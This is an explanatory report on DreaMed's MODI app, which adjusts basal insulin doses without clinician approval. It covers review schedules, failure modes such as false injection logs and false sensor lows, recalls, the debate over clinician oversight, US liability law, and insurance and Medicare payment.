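The plan works only if patients can reach the clinic by phone. For people starting insulin in England, NICE recommends a structured program that includes continuing phone support, advice on food, and help with low blood sugar and sudden changes in glucose. MODI adjusts the doses, but the clinic still has to provide the rest of the program.

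### Dates and measures for review

The schedule below is only a suggestion. The dates are close together at first because a wrong setting or a misunderstood instruction is likely to show up early.

| Time after starting | What to check |
|---|---|
| 3 to 7 days | Do sensor readings and injections reach the app? Does the patient understand the first plan? |
| 2 weeks | Time below 70 and 54 mg/dL, and whether the insulin used matches the log |
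| 6 weeks | The direction of dose changes, basal units per kilogram, and the fall in glucose between bedtime and morning |
| 12 weeks | HbA1c and time in range compared with the baseline, and whether to continue |
| Every 3 to 6 months | The same measures, plus weight, kidney function and other drugs |

The patient should stop following the app if time below 54 mg/dL stays above 1% after a dose cut. If HbA1c and time in range both started outside their goals and neither has improved after 12 weeks, the clinic should look for another cause or another treatment.

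It isn't public whether clinics can see MODI's recommendations. Clinics can usually view glucose readings through the sensor maker's sharing service, but they may have to ask the patient for screenshots of the dose plans.

### Injections that the log gets wrong

According to the 2023 manual, endo.digital assumes that the patient took the planned dose if the log contains no basal injections. It warns the clinician when there are too few entries to verify the plan or when the logged doses differ from it. MODI may produce similar warnings, but no clinician has to read them.

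The log can also contain injections that never happened. In a guide to the bolus calculator in its Diary app, DreaMed explains that tapping Save confirms that the patient intends to inject the dose. If the phone then rings and the patient forgets to inject, the dose still appears in the diary. It isn't clear whether basal entries work the same way.

Leftover insulin is a useful sign of missed injections. A standard pen holds 300 units, so a patient on 40 units a day should use about four pens a month. If she uses only two, she is probably missing half her doses. Her waking glucose may also swing from day to day.

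The clinician should first ask the patient why, without blame. A patient who forgets may need a reminder, while one who fears low blood sugar may need a higher glucose goal. The clinician should also reset the dose based on what the patient has actually been injecting.

### The invented patient skips half her doses

A hypothetical patient needs 40 units of basal insulin a night to wake with a glucose of 120 mg/dL, and her plan sets that dose. She skips half her injections but logs them all as taken, so she averages 20 units a night.

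In the earlier examples, each unit lowered her waking glucose by 2 mg/dL, which gives:

average waking glucose = 200 − 2 × average dose taken

With an average dose of 20 units, her average glucose is 160 mg/dL. The log shows 40 units every night, so the dose looks too small. Suppose the software raises it by 20% a week until her average glucose is 130 or lower. Twenty percent is the largest single change in basal insulin that endo.digital can recommend. MODI's limit isn't public.

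| Planned dose | Average dose taken | Average waking glucose | Waking glucose if she took every dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 20 units | 160 mg/dL | 120 mg/dL |
| 48 units | 24 units | 152 mg/dL | 104 mg/dL |
| 57 units | 28.5 units | 143 mg/dL | 86 mg/dL |
| 68 units | 34 units | 132 mg/dL | 64 mg/dL |
| 81 units | 40.5 units | 119 mg/dL | 38 mg/dL |

After four increases, her glucose is at goal and the log looks perfect. Then her daughter comes to stay and hands her the pen every night. Over the next two or three days, her waking glucose falls toward 38 mg/dL. The formula is unreliable at such low levels because the body releases glucose in response, but she could still lose consciousness.

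The first two increases would not have caused this, because even on 57 units every night she would still wake with a glucose of 86. The third makes the dose dangerous, so for this patient, checking her pens before a third increase in a row would have caught the problem in time.

The software could also be slow to correct the dose. The log shows 81 units both before and after the daughter's arrival, so nothing in it explains why the patient's glucose fell. If the software can cut the dose by only 20% at a time, the first cut lowers it to 65 units and raises her waking glucose to 70. A second cut, to 52 units, raises her glucose to 96. A clinician who learns what happened can return her to about 40 units in one step.

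| Safeguard | Would it help here? | Does MODI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each dose change | It slows the rise but doesn't stop it | Not public |
| Warning when logged doses differ from the plan | No, because the false log matches the plan | Not public |
| Maximum dose of 45 units for this patient | Yes; if she took 45 units every night, she would wake at 110 | Not public; no clinician has to set one |
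| Pen or cap that records injections | Yes, unless she dials doses without injecting them | Not public; MODIUS participants log by hand |
| Check for waking glucose that swings from day to day | Possibly | Not public |
| Comparing insulin used with the log | Yes | Not public; a clinic or pharmacy can do it |
| Low-glucose alarm | It can't prevent the overdose but may wake her | It comes from the sensor, if switched on |

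A maximum dose protects her only if it is appropriate for her. Endo.digital caps basal insulin for type 2 diabetes at 250 units a day, which is too high to have stopped this rise.

### False lows and missing readings

Lying on a sensor can squeeze fluid away from its filament and make the reading fall, sometimes below 54 mg/dL. The usual signs are a sudden drop at night without symptoms and a quick recovery when the person turns over. A finger prick during a false low shows normal glucose. Anyone who can't check should treat the low as real.

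Twenty minutes of falsely low readings each night is 1.4% of the day, which exceeds the 1% limit for time below 54 mg/dL. If the software then cuts the hypothetical patient's dose from 40 to 36 units, her waking glucose rises to 128 mg/dL, and a second 10% cut raises it to about 135. She can prevent the false readings by wearing the next sensor where she won't lie on it. Endo.digital can discard implausible readings and those that contradict a finger prick, but how MODI handles them isn't public.

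Gaps in the glucose readings, which show up as breaks in the curve, have ordinary causes such as a sensor that falls off, a flat phone battery or a late delivery from the pharmacy. Clinicians generally want readings for at least 70% of a two-week period, or about ten days, before they rely on the averages.

DreaMed's older software needs much less data. For type 2 diabetes, it requires six usable days out of 21, and a day is usable if it has one reading between 4 a.m. and noon. The software counts any reading in that window as fasting glucose. If someone works nights and eats at 8 a.m., a 10 a.m. reading may reflect the meal. If MODI has a similar rule, its advice could be wrong for shift workers even when the sensor works perfectly. After a long gap in the readings, or if the patient works nights, the clinic should check the readings behind any recommended dose increase.

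### A new drug, weight loss or illness

GLP-1 drugs and weight loss can each lower the amount of insulin a patient needs. The systematic review *Effects of intensive insulin therapy combined with non-insulin antihyperglycemic agents* pooled five studies in which people on intensive insulin treatment added a GLP-1 drug. Their daily insulin dose was 0.10 units per kilogram lower than with insulin alone (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). For the 90 kg patient, that is 9 units a day, with a range of about 2 to 17.

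If she needs 9 units less but stays on 40 units, her waking glucose falls from 120 to about 102 mg/dL, which is still safe. If she needs 17 units less, she wakes at 86 and has little margin against low glucose on a day when she eats less. The studies varied widely, so her response could be larger or smaller than either figure.

The visible signs are waking glucose that drifts down over several weeks, more frequent lows and repeated dose cuts by the app. The clinic should consider lowering the insulin dose when it prescribes the new drug rather than waiting for these signs, especially if glucose is already near its goal. There is less guidance on lowering insulin than on raising it, according to a review by Elhassan, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) of how to reduce insulin after starting a GLP-1 drug.

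Illness can raise or lower insulin needs. An infection usually raises glucose, but a person who is vomiting and can't eat may develop low blood glucose on their normal dose. If the app raises the dose during a week of flu, that dose may be too high after recovery. The manual tells clinicians to avoid endo.digital's recommendations when illness, a hospital stay, steroids or a major change in diet could have affected the past 21 days of data.

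No clinician applies that rule when a patient uses MODI, and it isn't public whether patients can pause the app's advice. Patients should call the clinic when they become ill and again when they recover, before accepting a new dose. They shouldn't stop basal insulin on their own just because they aren't eating. People who take an SGLT2 inhibitor need particular care, because these drugs can cause ketoacidosis even when glucose is close to normal.

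### Basal insulin that covers for meals

If glucose is high after dinner and stays high until morning, software that relies on waking readings may keep raising basal insulin. The main signs of this overbasalization are a steep overnight fall in glucose and a basal dose above about 0.5 units per kilogram.

The remedy is to stop raising the basal dose and treat the rise in glucose after meals instead. If lows have already started, the basal dose has to come down at the same time. A CGM shows this pattern clearly, but endo.digital's minimum of one morning reading a day isn't enough to reveal it. Its 250-unit ceiling is too high to prevent it, since 250 units equals 0.5 units per kilogram only for someone who weighs 500 kg. DreaMed hasn't published how MODI detects overbasalization, so the clinician should look for it at the six-week review.

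### Phone and software faults

A phone may lose its connection to the sensor or fail to upload data, leaving an old plan on the screen. The patient should check the plan's date before relying on it. If it is out of date, it is usually safest to stay on the last dose that worked, unless there have been lows, and not to take a larger dose to "catch up" when the app is working again.

Clock changes can also interfere with the advice. Endo.digital ignores the days around a daylight saving change, but if it detects that someone has reset a device's clock, it gives no recommendations for 21 days. Patients should tell the clinic before crossing time zones so it can adjust the time of the basal injection and review the dose by hand.

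Some faults, like the temporary data fault in the Smart Basal study, can produce a wrong recommendation that looks valid. A patient who uses MODI can guard against some of these errors by calling the clinic if the basal dose changes by more than 20% or the app recommends two increases within a week. Some of these calls may turn out to be about correct advice, but an unnecessary call is much less harmful than seriously low blood sugar.

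### Recalls and adverse events

For software that calculates insulin doses from CGM data, the FDA's database listed only the two recalls from 2025 and the one adverse event report mentioned earlier, as of June 2026.

In a late 2023 recall of a related product, Insulet warned people who used its Omnipod 5 app on Android phones that the bolus calculator could ignore a decimal point typed as the first character. Someone who entered .5 units could get 5, ten times the intended dose. MODI doesn't deliver insulin, so a patient has a chance to notice an error like this, but only if they know roughly what dose to expect.

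In November 2025, Abbott warned that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods. It reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be linked to the fault. This matters for MODI because MODIUS uses the Libre 3. An app that received falsely low readings could keep lowering a dose that was already too small. A finger prick is the simplest check when readings don't match how the person feels. Patients can also look up their sensor's serial number when the maker announces a recall.

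If a patient has a severe low while using MODI, the clinic should save the recommendation, the log, the sensor curve and the app's version number before anyone deletes or updates the app. It should also record which doses the patient actually injected. The clinic can then report the event to DreaMed and to MedWatch, the FDA's reporting program, even if it isn't sure the app caused the low.

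## Who answers for a dose no clinician approved

A clinician who prescribes MODI decides that insulin injections and the app both suit the patient. The clinician can also stop the app and should review the results. Between reviews, the software alone determines when the dose changes and by how much, and the patient may be the only person who sees the new dose before injecting it.

This makes MODI more autonomous than a bolus calculator but less autonomous than an automated pump. A calculator such as BlueStar recommends a single mealtime dose. The FDA describes the iLet, a pump system for type 1 diabetes, as using an algorithm "to determine and command insulin delivery".

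| | Bolus calculator | MODI | Automated pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the settings or regular doses | Clinician | Software | Mostly software |
| Who gives the insulin | Patient | Patient | Pump |
| Who can stop a bad dose beforehand | Patient | Patient | Usually nobody, for automatic doses |
| How long a mistake can last | One meal, unless a setting is wrong | Until the next dose change | Often minutes, because the pump can cut back |

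Patients using MODI inject their own insulin, much as they do with the calculator, but software sets the dose from week to week, which makes MODI more like the pump in that respect.

### The case for dropping approval

DreaMed's chief executive, Eran Atlas, mainly argues that patients wait too long between insulin adjustments. He told The Jerusalem Post that people can now track glucose continuously, but "insulin treatment is still only adjusted months apart".

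Clinicians with no stake in MODI describe the same problem. For its briefing on d-Nav, an older app that changes doses without a clinician's approval, NICE consulted three: the diabetologist Niall Furlong, the endocrinologist Roy Harper and Steven Kinnear, a family doctor who had been a paid consultant to d-Nav's maker. Two of them (the briefing doesn't say which) said that people often get dose advice only at clinic reviews every six or 12 months. The charity Diabetes UK told NICE that clinicians make dosing decisions at one to four appointments a year, too few to keep up with changing insulin needs.

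DreaMed also points to the shortage of specialists. It made the same argument in NoCamels' *Israeli Startup Gets New FDA Okay For AI-Led Diabetes Therapy* (2023) for software that still needed a professional's approval. The shortage is therefore a reason to use dosing software, but it doesn't show whether a nurse or family doctor should check the doses.

Supporters also say that approving routine changes wastes time. Pennic describes an administrative burden that "overwhelms primary care and endocrinology inboxes". In the Smart Basal study, clinicians changed only 14 of the 401 recommendations. If each review took two minutes, which is a guess, they would have spent about 13 hours on them.

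That result supports both sides. The clinicians didn't object to the dosing rule when the data were good, so approving those doses added little. But they caught the errors caused by bad data. Software could screen for some of these faults, but how well MODI does this isn't public.

Neither the American Diabetes Association nor the American Medical Association appears to have taken a public position on MODI. According to NICE, the Diabetes Association's 2021 standards recommended d-Nav as an alternative to a continuous glucose monitor for improving HbA1c with few episodes of low blood sugar. That recommendation doesn't amount to support for MODI, because d-Nav, unlike MODI, is set up by a clinician.

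### What an absent clinician would have noticed

The main objection is that software works from glucose readings and a log, while a clinician may notice that the patient is ill, confused or losing weight. Suppose a 78-year-old who has managed her insulin well for years starts to forget whether she has injected. A nurse who phones about her dose may hear her hesitate, but MODI receives only what she types.

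Supporters can reply that the nurse notices the hesitation only if she phones. A clinician who approves a dose on a screen without speaking to the patient sees much the same data as the software. If appointments are six months apart, nobody hears the hesitation between them, with or without MODI.

This reply is right about approval but doesn't justify less contact between clinicians and patients. A clinician who takes two minutes to approve one change a week spends 104 minutes a year on approvals, enough time for ten ten-minute phone calls. Clinicians would probably catch more illness and confusion in those calls than by approving 52 changes on a screen.

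One NICE expert expected d-Nav to make clinic reviews less frequent and free up time for other parts of diabetes care. Another said that some users need extra encouragement to use it consistently and safely, which means more contact with professionals. Both can be right about different patients, so a clinic shouldn't cut everyone's reviews just because the app adjusts their doses.

NICE's experts also stressed choosing the right patients, who must understand the advice and, according to one expert, have good awareness of low glucose. Diabetes UK thought such an app could particularly help people who struggle with arithmetic or can't easily get to a clinic, but warned that it would be harder to use for people with poor eyesight, a learning disability or few digital skills. Some of the people who would benefit most from automatic advice may therefore struggle to use it safely alone.

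### One mistake, many patients

A faulty version of MODI could give the same bad advice to every user whose data trigger the fault, whereas a doctor who habitually raises insulin too fast endangers only their own patients. If an update recommended too much insulin to one user in 200, then among 10,000 users, 50 could receive a dangerous dose in the same week.

The usual reply is that a company can correct its software for everyone at once, much faster than anyone could correct thousands of doctors. This helps only if the company finds the fault quickly, which is hard when patients don't report low blood sugar.

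A clinician's approval can also miss a bad dose. Someone who has approved 200 sensible recommendations may barely read the next one, and a clinic that sees one odd dose can't know that dozens of patients elsewhere got the same advice. DreaMed could reduce the risk by releasing each update to a few hundred users first and comparing their rates of low blood sugar with everyone else's. Whether it does this is not public.

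### Harm too rare for the trials

Opponents can also point out that the trials of MODI, including MODIUS, are too small to show how often it causes severe lows.

Supporters can answer that no large trial shows that having a clinician approve each change prevents severe low blood sugar either. They can also point out that insulin doses that are too low do harm every day without anyone reporting it as an adverse event. In the randomized d-Nav trial, dose changes that no clinician approved didn't lead to more episodes of low blood sugar.

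That trial is good evidence that dose changes can be safe without a clinician's approval, but d-Nav uses its own formula, so the result doesn't show that MODI's changes are safe.

### Evidence that would settle it

A trial could test whether clinician approval helps by giving MODI to every participant and randomly assigning half to receive each new dose directly and half to receive it only after their usual clinic approved it. If the approval group had fewer severe lows and a similar HbA1c, approval would be worth the time. If it had a higher HbA1c and just as many severe lows, approval would mainly cause delay. The trial should take place in ordinary practices, because a research team approves doses faster than a busy clinic does.

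Besides reviewing doses, someone has to count episodes of severe low blood sugar after launch, along with the number of people using the app, because a review can miss rare dangerous doses. Suppose clinicians checked 5,000 of MODI's recommendations and found none that was dangerous. By the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as 0.06%. If 10,000 people received weekly advice for a year, up to about 310 of their 520,000 recommendations could be dangerous. The real uncertainty would be larger, because many of the 5,000 would come from the same patients.

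Until such evidence exists, a sensible compromise would be to let the app make routine changes on its own and require a clinician's approval for unusual ones, such as an increase soon after an unexplained low blood sugar, a third increase in a row, or a basal dose above 0.5 units per kilogram. Most changes would still happen without waiting for approval, and clinicians could focus on the riskier doses. It isn't public whether MODI lets a clinic set such limits.

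### Who could be sued

US law has no special rule for software that doses patients without a clinician's approval. If a dose from MODI put someone in hospital, a court would apply ordinary law on negligence and defective products, which varies by state. Dinerstein, a doctor who summarized a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, lists the developer, the physician and, increasingly, the physician's employer as possible defendants. The signals from existing cases are "somewhat faint", according to the review.

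| What went wrong | Who is probably most exposed |
|---|---|
| A data fault leads the app to recommend 60 units instead of 20 | DreaMed |
| A doctor prescribes MODI to someone with type 1 diabetes, who then has a severe low | The doctor |
| The patient reports repeated lows and the clinic doesn't respond | The clinic and its staff |
| The patient logs injections she skipped, and the dose climbs too high | The patient, possibly with DreaMed |

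A malpractice claim has to show that the clinician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the injury. A doctor who never saw a dose is unlikely to be at fault just because it was wrong. But the doctor still has to choose a suitable patient, explain what to do about low blood sugar and follow up. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Medical Economics (2025) that doctors will be involved when a device works properly but they depart from the standard of care in using it.

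The standard of care is unclear for an app this new. Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* argue that under current law, doctors are safest using AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. They give the example of AI that recommends a higher drug dose than the doctor would. Doctors can't use MODI this way, because it sends the dose to the patient without the doctor seeing it. A cautious doctor may hold off on prescribing it until guidelines mention it.

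Simon expects the first AI cases to resemble ordinary device lawsuits, in which injured patients sue the manufacturer over a defect or negligence. A feature in Medical Economics (2025) from the same month also predicts claims of defective design and inadequate warnings over AI devices that the FDA authorized through the 510(k) or De Novo route.

In many states, a patient who alleges a defective design has to show that a safer one was feasible. The patient could point to d-Nav and Smart Basal, rival apps that let a clinician limit the dose. DreaMed could reply that MODI is meant for patients whose clinics don't have the time or expertise to set a limit, and that its software has its own dose limits.

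If a patient is partly at fault, courts in most states reduce her compensation by her share of the fault. For example, if a jury awards $500,000 but finds her 40% at fault because she kept a false log, she receives $300,000. In many states she receives nothing once her share passes about half, and in a few, any fault can defeat a negligence claim.

DreaMed might still be liable for a dose based on a faulty log, because manufacturers have to allow for mistakes they can foresee. In the Ljubljana study, few participants recorded even 70% of their doses. A patient's lawyer could argue that the company knew logs were unreliable and should have designed the app to account for that.

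### Warning the doctor or the patient

For most prescription drugs and devices, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then advises the patient. This learned intermediary rule assumes that the doctor weighs the risks for each patient, but with MODI the doctor does so only when prescribing the app.

Courts have made exceptions to the learned intermediary rule. In *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the maker of a contraceptive pill had to warn users directly, partly because women took an active part in choosing the pill and might see their doctor only once a year. MODI's users also follow the product's advice for months between appointments, and the company can show them a warning on screen at any time. The comparison is a good one, but the decision doesn't bind courts in other states, many of which apply the rule more strictly.

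### What 510(k) clearance does in court

Clearance gives a manufacturer much less protection from lawsuits than premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue under state law over a pacemaker part cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review had assessed equivalence to an older device rather than safety itself. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal law blocks most such claims when a device has premarket approval. DreaMed is therefore unlikely to defeat a lawsuit just by showing that the FDA cleared MODI.

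DreaMed might have a narrower defense. If the FDA's special controls for insulin dosing software apply to MODI, the company could argue that a state can't impose different requirements. A similar argument succeeded in *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a case about tampon warnings, where FDA rules specified what the label had to cover. The controls for dosing software are far more general. For example, they require limits on dosing errors but set no maximum dose, so they would probably block few claims about a bad dose.

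The company may still want to show a jury the clearance as evidence that it acted carefully. Courts differ on whether to allow this. In *Cisson v. C. R. Bard* (2016), a case about surgical mesh, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to keep evidence of 510(k) clearance from the jury, partly because it had little bearing on safety.

### What no court has decided

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability*, courts have not traditionally treated software without hardware as a product, and it remains an open question whether AI software in healthcare counts as one. If MODI isn't a product, a patient may have to prove that DreaMed was negligent, which is usually harder than proving that the app was defective.

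Courts may be moving toward treating apps as products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI that concerned the app's design, rather than the ideas it expressed, to proceed. A wrong insulin dose looks more like a design fault than an idea, although a company could argue that a recommendation is only information. In the European Union, a new directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

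Crowell & Moring also notes a proposal to apply malpractice standards to AI that replaces a physician's decisions. A court would ask whether a competent clinician would have recommended the same dose from the same data. That test would partly suit MODI, but DreaMed would benefit if clinicians commonly made the same mistake as the app.

*Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) gives software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease as an example of an autonomous medical system. Digital Diagnostics, which makes one such product, has said that it accepts liability for its diagnoses. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a similar principle that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and carry insurance. The principle isn't law, and it isn't public whether DreaMed offers clinics a similar commitment.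 A clinic should ask before prescribing MODI and get the answer in its contract.

### Price, launch and insurance

DreaMed doesn't appear to have published a price or launch date for MODI, and no insurer has announced that it will cover the app. d-Nav's price gives a rough idea of what a company might charge. According to NICE, its list price in Britain was about £100 a month in 2022, or £1,200 a year. A phone appointment with a specialist nurse cost about £39. At that rate, a nurse could make all 15 of the invented patient's dose increases for £585, about half the price of a year of d-Nav.

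The comparison leaves out the later changes that most people need, and it assumes the nurse has time. NICE also cites an analysis of people at high risk of foot ulcers, in which d-Nav saved £1,278 per person and added 0.009 years of healthy life, or about three days. That analysis used the older handheld device, and NICE found no published evidence for the company's claim that d-Nav reduces appointments.

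US insurers have paid for d-Nav. Caffrey reported in 2019 that Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan offered it to at-risk members in part of the state. ADCES lists the program as covered by Medicare, Medicaid and most commercial insurers, but that coverage includes support from the program's care specialists. The app is free to download. An app that needs no clinician may be cheaper to run, but it gives a clinic fewer services to bill for.

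Insurers will probably want better evidence than DreaMed has. PHTI, a nonprofit institute that assesses digital health products, argues that health plans need to judge whether the clinical benefits justify the added cost (PHTI, 2026). Its guide for providers, *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024), found that digital diabetes products would give most people with type 2 diabetes only a limited HbA1c benefit. Many of those products offer coaching and feedback rather than new insulin doses, so MODI could do better, but no trial with a comparison group shows that it does.

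### Medicare's ACCESS program

Many people who inject insulin for type 2 diabetes are old enough for Medicare. ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year Medicare experiment that began on 5 July 2026, pays organizations for improving patients' health with the help of technology. It already covers diabetes and will add heart failure and three other areas in spring 2027, according to Vaidya's *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (2026). In November, Medicare was sending people letters about the program, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), from the pharmacists' association NCPA.

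The payments are small. An organization can receive up to $420 for someone with diabetes in the first year and $210 in a follow-on year, according to *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The first-year maximum is $35 a month, which has to cover staff, reporting and any software. An app at d-Nav's British price would cost more than three times the whole payment.

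Medicare pays 80% of that amount and the patient owes the rest, though the organization may waive the patient's share. Medicare also withholds half of its own part until the end of the year. To earn the full amount, at least half of the organization's patients must meet every target that applies to them:

| Measure | Target after a year |
|---|---|
| HbA1c | Below 7.5%, or down by 1 point |
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 130 mm Hg, or down by 15 |
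| Weight | Body mass index below 30 with no more than 5% weight gain, or 5% weight loss |
| LDL cholesterol, if it is a diagnosed problem or the patient has artery disease | Below 100 mg/dL (70 with artery disease), or down by 30 |

MODI can directly help patients meet only one of the four targets, HbA1c. Even if 80% of patients met each target, only 41% would meet all four, assuming the outcomes are independent. More insulin also tends to cause weight gain, which can make the weight target harder to meet. The invented patient weighs 90 kg, and if her body mass index is 33, she would meet that target by losing 4.5 kg. A GLP-1 drug could help with both her weight and her HbA1c, so an organization in ACCESS has a financial reason to try one before paying for an insulin app.

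FDA clearance alone doesn't entitle DreaMed to these payments. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that Medicare doesn't pay companies for listing their tools in the ACCESS directory. DreaMed would have to enroll in Medicare as a provider and join the program, or sell MODI to an organization that has done both. Each participant must also have a physician clinical director who is responsible for the quality of care, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*.

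ACCESS also pays the patient's own doctor about $30, up to once every four months, for reviewing an update and recording any action, such as a change of drugs. That could fund a regular check on whether the patient should still be using the app, but it wouldn't fund approving weekly doses.

The program covers only people with Original Medicare. Private Medicare Advantage plans can set up something similar, and a health system that receives a fixed sum per patient could buy MODI to save its nurses time. For everyone else, access will depend on what DreaMed charges and whether their insurer agrees to pay.
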